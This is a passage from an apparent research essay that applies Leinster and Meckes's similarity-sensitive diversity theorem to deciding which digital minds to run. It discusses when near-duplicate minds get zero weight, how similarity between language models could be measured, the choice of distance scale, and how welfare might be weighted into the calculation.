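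Whether a mind gets zero weight therefore depends on the other minds on the list as well as on the mind itself. Suppose that s = 0.6 and the planner learns that the composer cannot be built. The best mix of the remaining three minds gives the generalist one sixth of the population. The generalist is the same as before, but it now resembles two specialists instead of three.

Leaving the generalist out raises diversity very little. At s = 0.6, giving it 1% of the population and splitting the rest equally among the three specialists lowers diversity from 1.744 to 1.742 at both order 2 and order 0. Diversity falls even at order 0, which gives the most weight to rare types, because the generalist makes every specialist slightly more ordinary. A 5% share would lower diversity of order 2 to 1.733. None of these numbers depends on how well any of the four minds fares.

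### Family trees keep every type

The generalist could not exist if the similarities came from a family tree. Leinster calls a similarity matrix ultrametric if it has the pattern of such a tree:

Z_ik ≥ min(Z_ij, Z_jk) for all i, j and k

and if every type is more similar to itself than any two different types are to each other. The inequality means that, among any three types, the two lowest similarities are equal. B and C have a similarity of 0.9, and A has the same similarity, 0.2, to both. The generalist breaks the pattern. It has similarity s to each of two specialists, but they have the lower similarity s² to each other.

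When Z is ultrametric, there is exactly one maximizing mix, and it keeps every type, however similar some of them are. Leinster credits an earlier, indirect proof of part of this result to Pavoine, Ollier and Pontier. The exclusion rule gives a short proof that no type is excluded.

Suppose a maximizing mix left out type i, and let j be the type in the mix most similar to i. For any other type k in the mix, i is no more similar to k than to j, so the ultrametric inequality makes j at least as similar to k as i is. Type j also has similarity 1 to its own instances, while i has a similarity of less than 1 to them, so j is strictly more ordinary than i. But by the rule, a type left out is at least as ordinary as any type kept, so the mix cannot have left i out.

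This covers many of the near-duplicates people would think of first. If a company fine-tunes a model into five versions, and similarity depends only on when the versions diverged, the planner keeps all five. The result would not apply if the company merged two of the versions into a sixth, because the sixth would have two parents and could sit between them, as the generalist sits between the specialists.

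### A near-duplicate that does drop out

Some near-duplicates do get zero weight. If two versions of a mind, A and A′, have a similarity of 0.95, and a third mind B has a similarity of 0.5 to A and 0.6 to A′, then A′ gets zero weight because it is closer to B.

If A and B each have half the population, both have an ordinariness of 0.75 and diversity is 1.333. A′ is more ordinary than either, at (0.95 + 0.6)/2 = 0.775. The equal mix of A and B is the most diverse. Only three other subsets have more than one type. A′ with B has a diversity of 1.25, and A with A′ has 1.026. The subset of all three is ruled out because the equations give A′ a negative weight.

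A′ drops out because it is more similar to B than A is. If its similarity to B were 0.5, like A's, the three minds would fit a family tree, and A and A′ would each get 25.6% of the population. As that similarity rises from 0.5, the share of A′ shrinks, and at 0.55 the planner runs no instances of A′.

Whether such scores can occur depends on how the planner measures similarity. Under the distance-based formula from the previous section, e^(−d), no type gets zero weight when there are only three. To see why, suppose the best mix of types X, Y and M leaves out M.

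- The best mix has at least two types, because two types always have a higher diversity than one. So X and Y have half the population each, and both have an ordinariness of (1 + z)/2, where z is their similarity.
- Let x and y be the similarities of M to X and to Y. The ordinariness of M is (x + y)/2, so the rule requires x + y ≥ 1 + z.
- The distance from X to Y is at most the distance from X to M plus the distance from M to Y. Since adding distances multiplies the similarities, this means z ≥ xy.
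- Together these give x + y ≥ 1 + xy, which rearranges to (1 − x)(1 − y) ≤ 0. But M is a distinct type, so x and y are both below 1 and the product is positive. This is a contradiction.

The scores for A, A′ and B fail at the third step, since 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 is more than 0.5. If we converted them to distances, going from A to B through A′ would be shorter than going directly. A planner might still end up with such scores if it represents each mind as a list of numbers and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is a common way to compare data.

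Once there are four types, similarities that fit distances no longer guarantee that every type is kept. The specialists and the generalist are an example, since their similarities fit distances in which the generalist lies at the centre of a star. One of two near-duplicates can also be left out, and the one at risk is the one more similar to the other types. Let A, B and C have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and let A′ have a similarity of 0.95 to A and 0.63 to both B and C. These similarities all fit distances. With a third of the population each, A, B and C have an ordinariness of 0.733, while A′ has 0.737 and gets zero weight.

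### The exact conditions for keeping every type

Leinster and Meckes give precise conditions on Z under which maximizing diversity loses no types. A matrix can have several maximizing mixes, and some may keep every type while others don't, so they give one condition for at least one of these mixes to keep every type and another for all of them to do so.

At least one maximizing mix keeps every type exactly when Z is positive semidefinite and has a weighting in which every number is positive (their Proposition 11.2). Positive semidefinite means that xᵀZx, the sum of x_i Z_ij x_j over all i and j, is at least 0 for every list of numbers x. For a symmetric matrix, this is the same as having no negative eigenvalues.

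Proposition 11.3 gives the condition under which every maximizing mix keeps every type. The condition is the same except that Z must be positive definite, meaning that xᵀZx is above 0 unless every x_i is 0. There is then only one maximizing mix, and removing any type lowers the maximum diversity.

The first condition comes from considering a maximizing mix that contains every type. Let x be a reshuffle of the population, a list of changes to the shares that add up to zero. Since all the types are equally ordinary, the first-order effects cancel, and the expected similarity of two random instances changes from 1/D_max to 1/D_max + xᵀZx. If xᵀZx were negative, a small reshuffle in that direction would make the population more diverse, which is impossible. If xᵀZx is 0 for some reshuffle, the planner can keep reshuffling in the same direction without changing the diversity until one type runs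 out.

As an invented example, suppose each mind is either bold or cautious and either sociable or solitary, which makes four types. Two minds that differ in both traits have a similarity of 0, and two that differ in only one have a similarity of z.

| Similarity z | Maximizing mixes | D_max |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A quarter each, and no other | 4/(1 + 2z) |
| Exactly 0.5 | Any mix that splits both traits evenly | 2 |
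| Above 0.5 | Either pair of opposites, half each | 2 |

When z is below 0.5, the matrix is positive definite and diagonally dominant. At exactly 0.5, it is positive semidefinite but not positive definite, and the planner gets the same diversity from running all four types as from running just the bold sociable mind and its cautious solitary opposite. Above 0.5, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Its weighting is still positive, and a quarter each is still a flat mix, but at z = 0.8 that mix has a diversity of only 1.54. Either pair of opposites alone gives the planner more diversity.

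The middle row's z = 0.5 is also what we get from a simple measure of similarity, the fraction of traits that two minds share. Suppose the planner uses this measure and describes minds by 20 yes-or-no traits, which makes 1,048,576 types. If a fraction a of the population has a given trait, two random instances match on it with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is at least 1/2. The expected similarity is the average of these probabilities, so no mix has a diversity above 2 at order 2, and by the main theorem the maximum is 2 at every order. A population split equally between two opposite types reaches this maximum, so the planner could leave out the other types, more than a million of them, without losing any diversity by this measure.

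### How ecologists found the same effect

Before Leinster and Meckes proved their theorem, ecologists knew that maximizing diversity could eliminate species. They had seen this happen with Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the expected dissimilarity between two randomly chosen individuals. The same mixes of species maximize both Rao's entropy and diversity of order 2.

Older indices that ignore similarity don't have this effect. Ricotta, Campagner and colleagues explain in *Diversity in a fuzzy world* that Shannon entropy and the Simpson index are both highest when every species is equally common.

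Leinster credits the observation to Izsák and Szeidl, among others, and notes that Shimatani explored the same effect in genetics. *Rao's quadratic entropy as a measure of functional diversity* used a real data set to show that the mixes that maximize the index often leave out some species entirely. It also reported that the index can fall when the number of species rises, and called this unexpected.

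Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, showed that several mixes can maximize Rao's index for the same set of distances, and that some use fewer categories than others. Two of these mixes may have no categories in common and still have a difference of zero on a standard measure of how populations differ, which is based on the same index. For example, with the four minds at z = 0.5, if one planner runs the first pair of opposites and another runs the second pair, the measured difference between their populations is zero.

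Pavoine and Bonsall also found that the index's behaviour at its maximum depends strongly on the choice of distance. Squared distance is especially severe because it gives zero weight to every point inside the smallest circle that encloses them all. The expected squared distance between two random points is twice the variance of their positions, and the variance is largest when all the weight is on the edge of that circle, balanced around its centre. The documentation for DescTools' *DivCoefMax*, a function for maximizing Rao's index, includes an example with the locations of 94 French departments, and its code draws the circle using only three of them.

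The same thing happens to the adjustable trait from the previous section, whose settings run from 0 to 2. With a similarity of e^(−d), the best mix spreads half the population over the settings between the extremes. With a similarity of 1 − d²/4, the best mix puts half the population at each extreme and nobody in between. Both formulas rank pairs of settings in the same order, from most to least alike. But e^(−d) falls steeply as soon as two settings differ, while 1 − d²/4 hardly falls at first, so under the second formula neighbouring settings count as almost the same.

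Under the theorem, the same mixes maximize diversity at every order q above 0, so a planner cannot bring the generalist back by giving more weight to rare types. Before 2009, an ecologist who disliked the loss of species could have blamed Rao's index and looked for a different order.

### Lowering the similarities

Leinster and Meckes offer a different response to the objection that zero weight is unacceptable. They argue that it assumes the distinction between species is highly valuable, since losing one of two nearly identical species would otherwise matter little. They say anyone who holds that view should give different species low similarities in the model. If all these similarities are low enough, a single mix maximizes diversity, and it keeps every species.

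This works for the generalist. If the planner decides that the difference between a generalist and a specialist matters enough to lower their similarity, s, from 0.6 to 0.4, the generalist gets 6.25% of the population.

This remedy is less attractive when the list of types is long. The general guarantee requires each type's similarities to all the others to add up to less than 1, so with a thousand types the average similarity has to be below about 0.001. Equal shares then already give a diversity of more than 500, at least half of the highest value possible, and similarity has little effect. A family tree avoids this problem because it keeps every type even when many similarities are high, but the planner can't impose a tree on minds that don't fit one.

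The reply also changes what the similarity matrix is for if the planner lowers a score because the best mix left out a mind that ought to exist. The score then reflects a judgement about which minds should exist, so the calculation is no longer an independent argument for running them. The matrix still describes the minds if the planner lowers a score only because two minds are less alike than it indicated.

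A planner who wants to keep the two separate could leave the scores unchanged and set a minimum share for every type. For the generalist at s = 0.6, a minimum of 1% reduces diversity by about 0.1%. However, the theorem applies only if the planner can choose any shares. Leinster and Meckes point out that it fails under some constraints and leave open under which constraints it still holds, so with a minimum share the best mix might depend on q again.

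## Where would similarity scores between minds come from?

The theorem holds for any symmetric table of similarities, so someone has to choose the scores before applying it. For species, Leinster and Meckes suggest sources such as shared DNA or the time since two species split from a common ancestor. Digital minds have no standard similarity measure, and the choice of measure can change the measured diversity of the same population severalfold.

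### What counts as one type

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a company can copy, adjust with further training (fine-tuning) and run in millions of conversations at once. It may take on a different character, or persona, in each conversation. A planner could treat any of these as the type. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes six framings of an AI self: the weights, a running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and a model with its tools and setting.

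*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers three of the possibilities in detail. A mind could be a virtual instance, which is roughly one model's side of one conversation. It could be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation whose persona drifts would contain two minds. Or it could be everything in a model that produces a given persona, so all of that model's conversations with the persona would belong to one mind. The paper concludes that all three are serious candidates.

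The planner doesn't have to settle this completely, because dividing a type into almost identical subtypes barely changes diversity, as with the taxonomist's split species. Suppose the planner splits every type into any number of subtypes, with a similarity of at least 0.99 between subtypes of the same type and unchanged similarities to everything else. Every similarity in the new table is at least 99% of the old one, so every ordinariness, and any average of them, is at least 99% of what it was. Diversity is one divided by that average, so it rises by about 1% at most, whatever the order q. A million conversations with one model, all at least 0.99 similar to each other, have a diversity of at most about 1.01. Leinster and Meckes do not give this bound.

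Similarity scores can't settle a disagreement about what to count, however. Suppose model X holds nine million conversations, model Y holds one million, and the two models have nothing in common. If each conversation counts as an instance, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the diversity of order 2 is 1.22. If each model counts as a single mind, the shares are equal and the diversity is 2. Leinster and Meckes accept any measure of abundance that seems relevant, such as the number of individual plants or the ground they cover, so the theorem applies to either count.

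### Similar outputs

What models write is the easiest thing to compare. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, put 279 open-ended questions to 18 language models and kept at least 30 usable answers per question from each. Most of the models came from five families, including Qwen and Gemma, and the others included light models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers compared the answers in 25 ways and put the results on one scale:

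N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same question, D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model, and D_random is the average distance between answers drawn at random from all questions and models. N is 1 when two models' answers differ no more than answers from the same model do, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers.

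A planner could use N as an average similarity. When n types have equal shares and the average similarity between two different types is z, the diversity of order 2 is n/(1 + (n − 1)z). The last column below gives this value for the 18 models, which Qiu and colleagues do not calculate.

| What the measure compares | N | Diversity of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 | 1.10 |
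| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 | 1.23 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.341 | 2.65 |
| Use of headers | 0.242 | 3.52 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 | 6.62 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts on related topics get similar lists. The 18 models are only slightly more diverse than a single type when their similarity is measured with embeddings, but as diverse as six or seven completely dissimilar types when it is measured by their closing phrases.

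Eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Their ratings of meaning correlated less with embedding similarity (0.417) than with sentence-by-sentence matching (0.606), and their ratings of form had no significant correlation with embedding similarity. But a planner choosing between minds may not care much about form, since two minds that end their messages differently could be alike in every respect that matters.

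Similarity scores also depend on the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same question look alike. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter baseline. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, so a score for two models depends partly on their instructions.

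Studies disagree about whether language models are becoming more alike. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and measured distances between embeddings of the answers. Across families, models released later gave answers that were closer together. The prompts came from benchmarks, and many had right answers, so some of this convergence may only mean that newer models get more of them right. Qiu and colleagues also found convergence in overall meaning between 2024 and 2026, but models had grown further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

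### Similar mistakes

Similarity scores between language models could come from comparing their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average for 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

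The measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions, so *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) also reports the fraction of items missed by either model that both got wrong. Agreement also varies with the task. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and the average correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for how specific the text was.

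A planner also has to decide what counts as a similarity of 0. If the planner uses the HELM agreement rates unchanged as similarities, an equal mix of the 71 models has a diversity of 1.65. If chance agreement counts as a similarity of 0, the average similarity drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and the diversity rises to 2.45.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built the correction for chance into a measure called CAPA:

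CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures how similar two models are by correcting their observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement is computed from the probabilities each model gives to the answer options, and chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. Without the correction, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would look alike simply because both are usually right, and so agree at least 81% of the time. Among 130 models, CAPA rose with capability.

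CAPA scores can't be used in the theorem unchanged, because they can be negative. If two minds had a similarity of −1, an equal mix would give each an ordinariness of 0, and diversity would be one divided by zero. The theorem also requires each mind's similarity to itself to be positive, but a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the options has a CAPA of 0 with itself. The planner would have to replace these values by hand.

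### A mix of four models

In their text, Kim and colleagues give exact HELM agreement rates for two pairs of models. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B have a rate of 0.97, which is unsurprising because the vision model builds on the text-only one. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have a rate of 0.9987, although the researchers know of no publicly stated connection between them. Suppose, for illustration, that each Llama has a similarity of 0.6, the HELM average, to each of the other two models.

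The maximizing mix then gives each Llama 25.5% of the population and each of the other two models 24.5%, for a diversity of 1.256. An equal mix of just one Llama and text-unicorn would reach 1.250, so including the remaining two models adds almost nothing to diversity.

The best shares are much less stable than the maximum diversity. If Palmyra's similarity to both Llamas were 0.602 instead of 0.600, the best mix would leave Palmyra out and give text-unicorn 49%, while the diversity would still be 1.256. If text-unicorn had the slightly higher score, it would drop out instead. If every score in the table is accurate to within 5%, the maximum diversity is also accurate to within about 5%, by the same reasoning as for subtypes. That bound doesn't apply to the best shares, so an error too small to notice could change whether the planner runs a near-duplicate.

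### Similar internals and shared ancestry

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so a planner might prefer to compare what happens inside them. Researchers usually do this by showing both models the same inputs and recording their internal activity. For each model, they make a table of how similarly it represents each pair of inputs, then compare the two tables. Goel and colleagues note that such methods depend on the models' weights and activations, which companies often keep private, and that the results are harder to interpret than comparisons of the models' answers.

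Researchers also disagree about what the internals show. Qiao and colleagues describe the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' claim that different networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found more divergence than the hypothesis predicts. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between networks for different kinds of data, such as images and text, weakens substantially as the sample grows to millions of items. Outputs could become more alike whether or not the internals converge.

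Ancestry is easier to look up. Leinster and Meckes give an example for species, with similarity scores of 0.8 within a genus, 0.5 within a family and 0 otherwise. A planner could give 0.8 to models fine-tuned from the same base and 0.5 to other models from the same company. These scores follow the family-tree pattern, so the best mix would keep every type. But text-unicorn and Palmyra would get a similarity of 0 because they come from different companies, even though they make almost exactly the same mistakes. A shared company is also not a strong predictor of similarity. It adds only 0.022 to the HELM agreement rate in Kim and colleagues' regression, and 11 of the 32 models in Qiao and colleagues' main comparison have their nearest neighbour in another family.

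Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, makes a model's ancestry even less clear. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models use software tools in customer-service tasks. They looked at optional steps, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it, and habits, such as checking a change after making it. They ignored steps the task requires, such as the cancellation itself. On their overall score, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was 82.7% similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 (83.0%) and higher than GPT-5 (76.1%). This doesn't prove that Kimi-K2 learned from Claude, but in a controlled experiment, distillation raised a model's similarity to its teacher and lowered its similarity to another model.

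The best mix is guaranteed to keep every type if the distances between types fit a tree in which all the types are equally far from the root. Qiao and colleagues found that their distances nearly fit a tree on average, but their test allows branches of any length. The generalist and the three specialists pass that test perfectly, because they form a star with the generalist at the centre, yet the best mix can still leave the generalist out.

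### Similar experiences

If the planner cares about variety in what minds feel, all of these measures assess the wrong thing, because similar outputs do not show that two systems have similar experiences, or that either has any experience at all.

Research on "qualia structure" comes closest to a direct comparison. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Researchers ask people how similar pairs of colours look and put the answers in a table for each person or group. They can then compare tables by assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) recommends a stricter test, which a study of 93 colours used. A computer matches the two sets of colours so that the tables agree as closely as possible, without using colour labels. If it pairs red with red,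 the two structures correspond in detail. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applies the same technique to people and neural networks judging pictures of objects, and gives an example where it distinguishes models that the simpler comparison can't.

This method compares relations between experiences, so it could miss a difference in the experiences themselves. If someone's colours formed a perfectly regular circle, rotating the circle would swap red and green without changing any similarity. The method also produces similarity scores for systems that may feel nothing. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) found that large language models' colour similarities correspond to people's. But a model could learn from text which colours people find alike without seeing any colours.

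*An algebraic theory to discriminate qualia in the brain* (2023) points out that people can compare two colours but find it hard to compare experiences of different types, such as a colour and a sound, so it gives each type its own space. To get one similarity score for two whole minds, the planner would have to decide how much colour, sound, pain and every other type of experience should count.

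### How far apart is "far"?

Suppose the planner has settled on a distance d between minds and uses the earlier formula e^(−d), but with an adjustable unit of distance:

Z = e^(−td)

where t sets the scale. With a small t, even distant minds count as alike. With a large t, even close neighbours have almost nothing in common.

Suppose the generalist is at distance d from each of the three specialists, who are 2d from each other. Its similarity to each specialist is e^(−td). The generalist gets zero weight when this similarity is at least 1/2, which means td is at most ln 2, or about 0.693. It gets positive weight when td is larger.

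| td | Generalist's best share | D_max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.693 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 2.39 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.28 |
| 5 | 24.7% | 3.96 |

With ten specialists, the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.20.

No theorem determines t. Because one mix is best at every order, the planner doesn't have to choose q, but that result applies only after the planner has chosen t. Deciding which minds are identical and which have nothing in common doesn't determine t either, because changing t raises every similarity to the same power, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Doubling t does, however, turn a similarity of 0.6 into 0.36, which raises the generalist's share of the best mix from zero to 8.5%.

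Real data have the same problem. In Qiao and colleagues' main comparison, the closest two of the 32 models are about 6.8 apart, in the embedding program's units. At t = 1, no two models would have a similarity above about 0.0011, and the maximum diversity would be close to 32, the highest possible value. Any t above 0.51 keeps all 32 models in the mix, including GPT-2 from 2019. As t approaches 0, the maximum diversity falls to 1. By adjusting t, a planner could get any value between 1 and 32 from the same distances.

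A planner who is unsure about t can average the similarity tables for the possible values of t, weighted by their probabilities. This gives the right expected value for every mix because the expected similarity of two random instances is a sum of similarities weighted by the shares. The averaged table is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it. If td is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the generalist gets 12.7% of the population, though it would get nothing if td were known to be 0.5. This method minimizes expected similarity, which is not quite the same as maximizing expected diversity.

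### Does the scale hide a value judgement?

The earlier objection to lowering scores to rescue a mind also applies to t. Someone can pick a large t if they want the generalist to exist or a small one if they don't, and claim either way that a theorem supports them.

The natural reply is that every diversity index needs a judgement about similarity. The most common indices ignore similarity, which amounts to making t infinite, so a model and a light fine-tune of it count as being as different as a human emulation and a chess program. An explicit similarity table at least lets other people see the assumption and argue about particular entries.

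That is a good answer to someone who prefers a simpler index, but it doesn't justify any particular t. The judgement is also easy to miss when a program produces the numbers. As Qiu and colleagues note, developers train embedding models mainly for matching and retrieving texts, which rewards attention to topic. If a planner uses one to report that 18 models have a diversity of 1.10, that figure relies on a notion of similarity developed for text search.

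The planner can make the choice of t harder to manipulate by fixing it before calculating any mix, using minds that are not on the list. For example, a group of people could agree on two familiar minds they consider half alike, then set t to 0.693 divided by the distance between them. The group would still be making a value judgement, but without knowing which types its choice would remove.

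## What does diversity say about how many minds to run and how well they fare?

A maximizing mix specifies what proportion of the population each type should have. It doesn't determine how many minds there should be or how well their lives should go, because the formula for diversity includes neither population size nor welfare.

### Three minds or three million

The three specialists with a similarity of 0.36 to each other have a diversity of 1.744 whether the planner runs one instance of each or a million. Leinster and Meckes compare diversity to temperature and density, which physicists call intensive quantities because, unlike extensive quantities such as mass and heat, they don't depend on how much of a substance there is. If half a forest burns down or a patient loses 90% of their gut bacteria, the loss may be a disaster, but diversity stays the same if the species were well mixed.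 Similarly, a power cut that stopped a random half of a billion digital minds would barely change their diversity.

The number of minds matters only because the planner can't run a fraction of an instance. With the similarities of the newt and the two frogs, four instances split 2, 1 and 1 have a diversity of 1.4545 at order 2, close to the maximum of 1.4557. The best shares are 11/23, 6/23 and 6/23, so 23 instances are enough to reach the maximum, and running more can't increase diversity further.

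Longer lists of types need more instances, but not many more. When the planner rounds the best shares to whole instances, the first-order effects cancel, as with the small reshuffles described earlier, so the loss depends only on the square of the rounding error. With n types, N instances and similarities of at most 1, careful rounding lowers the diversity of order 2 by at most a fraction n³/(4N²). (Leinster and Meckes do not give this bound.) For a thousand types, a million instances therefore come within 0.03% of the maximum.

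Copying every instance once leaves diversity unchanged, while adding an equally large and diverse population that has nothing in common with the first doubles it. Leinster calls this doubling the replication principle. But the planner chooses from a fixed list of types, so once there are enough instances to approximate the diversity-maximizing shares, diversity gives no reason to run more.

Diversity gives no reason to avoid running fewer minds, either. The wholly dissimilar models X and Y from earlier have nine million instances and one million, respectively, and a diversity of 1.22 at order 2. Running eight million more instances of Y would raise the diversity to 2, and so would running eight million fewer of X. The first change results in eighteen million minds and the second in two million, but both outcomes are equally good by this measure.

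### Minds that suffer

The formula also does not include welfare. Suppose two contented minds have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and a third mind, which is in constant pain, has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Diversity is highest when each contented mind makes up 29% of the population and the mind in pain makes up 42%. Leaving out the mind in pain would lower the maximum diversity from 2.09 to 1.33. The shares would be the same if the first two minds were in pain and the third was contented.

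Including feelings in the similarity table could make this worse. If similarity measures how alike two minds' experiences are, then being in pain makes a mind less similar to contented minds, which tends to raise that mind's share.

Leinster and Meckes set out to measure diversity, not the overall value of a population, so none of this is an error in the mathematics. It is a problem for a planner who treats the measure as a complete guide to what to run.

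The simplest fix is to exclude every type of mind whose life is not worth living before looking for the best mix. That removes the mind in pain, but it makes a type's share of the population change abruptly at the threshold. The third mind would get 42% of the population if its life were just barely worth living, but nothing if it were slightly worse. The planner would also still be indifferent between a barely content mind and a flourishing one.

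### Multiplying diversity by average welfare

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem when they want a set of designs or solutions to be both varied and good. In *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Dieng (2024) multiplied the Vendi Score of a set by the average quality of its items. A planner could likewise multiply Leinster–Cobbold diversity by average welfare, although Nguyen and Dieng do not consider minds.

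However, the best mix would then depend on the order q, so the planner would have to choose one. For example, if two minds have nothing in common and their welfare is 1 and 0.5, the product of diversity and average welfare at order infinity is highest when each mind has half the population. At order 2, it is highest when the better-off mind has 58%. At order 0, diversity is 2 as long as both minds are present, so the planner can always raise the product slightly by making the worse-off mind rarer, and there is no best mix.

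Maximizing the product can also mean running minds that suffer. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), which uses the same score to compare algorithms, notes that the score is meaningful only if the average quality is not negative, but individual items can still have negative quality. In the example with the mind in pain, suppose that mind has a welfare of −0.5, meaning its life is worse than no life at all, and the contented minds each have a welfare of 1. The product at order 2 is highest when the mind in pain makes up 5.9% of the population, because the gain in diversity outweighs the loss in average welfare.

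### Values as well as shares

Leinster's book contains a more general tool. He considers a whole made of parts with relative sizes p_i and values v_i, and asks how to combine these into a value for the whole. His answer is a family of value measures, again indexed by the order q:

V = ( p_1^q v_1^(1−q) + … + p_n^q v_n^(1−q) )^(1/(1−q))

The sum runs over the parts that are present, and as before, the formula has limits at orders 1 and infinity. It can also be read as a weighted average of the ratios v_i/p_i, where q sets the kind of average. Leinster proves that, for positive values, these are the only formulas that satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. For example, raising the value of a part should never lower the value of the whole, and combining all the parts at once should give the same result as first combining them into groups.

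Diversity is a special case of V. If every type has a value of 1, V is the Hill number. If the value of each type is its share divided by its ordinariness, V is the similarity-sensitive diversity. Leinster also applies the formula to the welfare of citizens, treating each citizen as an equal-sized part of society. The order q then controls how much priority the worst-off get. At order 0, the value of a society is the sum of its citizens' welfare, as in classical utilitarianism. At order infinity, it depends only on the welfare of the worst-off citizen, a view that Leinster associates with the philosopher John Rawls.

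For fixed values, V is at most their sum, and at every order q above 0 it reaches the sum only when the shares are proportional to the values. With values of 1 and 0.5, equal shares give a V of 1.33 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity, while shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give 1.5 at both. The same mix is best at every order, as in the maximum-diversity theorem.

To apply this to minds, the planner has to decide whether the value of a type grows with the number of its instances. In the formula, v_i is the value of a whole type, divided equally among its instances. Leinster considers the case where the value of each species is its number of individuals. The value of the whole is then, at every order, the total number of individuals, however they are divided among species.

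Leinster does not do this, but the same calculation works if we define a type's value as its number of instances times the welfare of one instance. The value of the whole is then the total number of instances times an average of their welfare. This depends on numbers and welfare but not on variety, so the planner does best by running only the happiest type. If a type's value is instead the welfare of one typical instance, however many instances there are, variety still matters but the total number does not.

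### Putting welfare into the similarity table

The planner who keeps variety still needs to account for similarities between types. An example from Leinster and Meckes is a starting point. Their theorem requires only that each type's similarity to itself be positive, not that it be 1. Suppose different types have nothing in common, and type i has a similarity of 1/r_i to itself, where the numbers r_i are positive and add up to 1. The ordinariness of type i is then p_i/r_i, where p_i is its share, so a type with a small r_i becomes ordinary even at a small share. All the types are equally ordinary when p_i = r_i for every i, and this is the only mix that maximizes diversity.

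The diversity in Leinster and Meckes's example is the same as Leinster's value measure with v_i = r_i, so the planner can read r_i as the welfare of a typical instance of type i. Leinster and Meckes don't interpret r_i this way themselves, and use the example to recover a classical result in information theory. The r_i don't have to add up to 1, because scaling them all by the same factor scales every diversity by that factor and leaves the best shares unchanged.

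The next step is to combine these weights with similarities between types. Neither the paper nor the book does this, so what follows is an unpublished extension of their example.

The obvious method is to divide each type's ordinariness by its welfare, which means replacing Z_ij with Z_ij/r_i. But if r_i and r_j differ, the new similarity of i to j differs from that of j to i, and the theorem no longer applies. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two welfare levels avoids this:

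Y_ij = Z_ij / √(r_i r_j)

The new table Y is symmetric, has no negative entries, and gives each type a positive similarity to itself, 1/r_i. So at least one mix maximizes welfare-weighted diversity at every order q. If Z has no negative eigenvalues, neither does Y, so the cases that were easy to compute stay easy. When types have nothing in common, their best shares are proportional to their welfare. The best mix is the same as without welfare weights if all types are equally well off.

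The weighted diversity is no longer an effective number of types. For example, a population with only one type whose welfare is 0.5 has a weighted diversity of 0.5.

### When a worse-off near-duplicate drops out

Suppose there are two types with similarity z, and the second has half the welfare of the first. With r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 0.5, the new similarity between them is z/√0.5, or about 1.414z, and the second type's similarity to itself is 2. If both types are present in a flat mix, then

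p_1 + 1.414z p_2 = 1.414z p_1 + 2 p_2

Solving this gives the second type a share of (1 − 1.414z)/(3 − 2.828z), which falls to 0 when z reaches 1/√2, or about 0.707. Above that point, the formula's value is negative, so the planner runs only the first type.

| Similarity z | Second type's best share, unweighted | Second type's best share, at half the welfare | Highest weighted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
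| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 23.2% | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 11.6% | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

With the weights, the common belief that maximizing diversity removes near-duplicates becomes true, provided that one of the two is worse off by enough.

In general, the worse-off of two types gets zero weight when

z ≥ √(r_2/r_1)

The threshold is a similarity of 0.949 for a type with 90% of the other's welfare and 0.316 for a type with 10%, so a type with much lower welfare can drop out even if it is quite unlike the other. If their similarity is 0.999, a type that is 0.1% worse off gets 25% of the population, and one that is 0.2% worse off gets nothing. Nobody could measure a digital mind's welfare that precisely, so for very close duplicates the choice between running both and running one would depend on measurement error.

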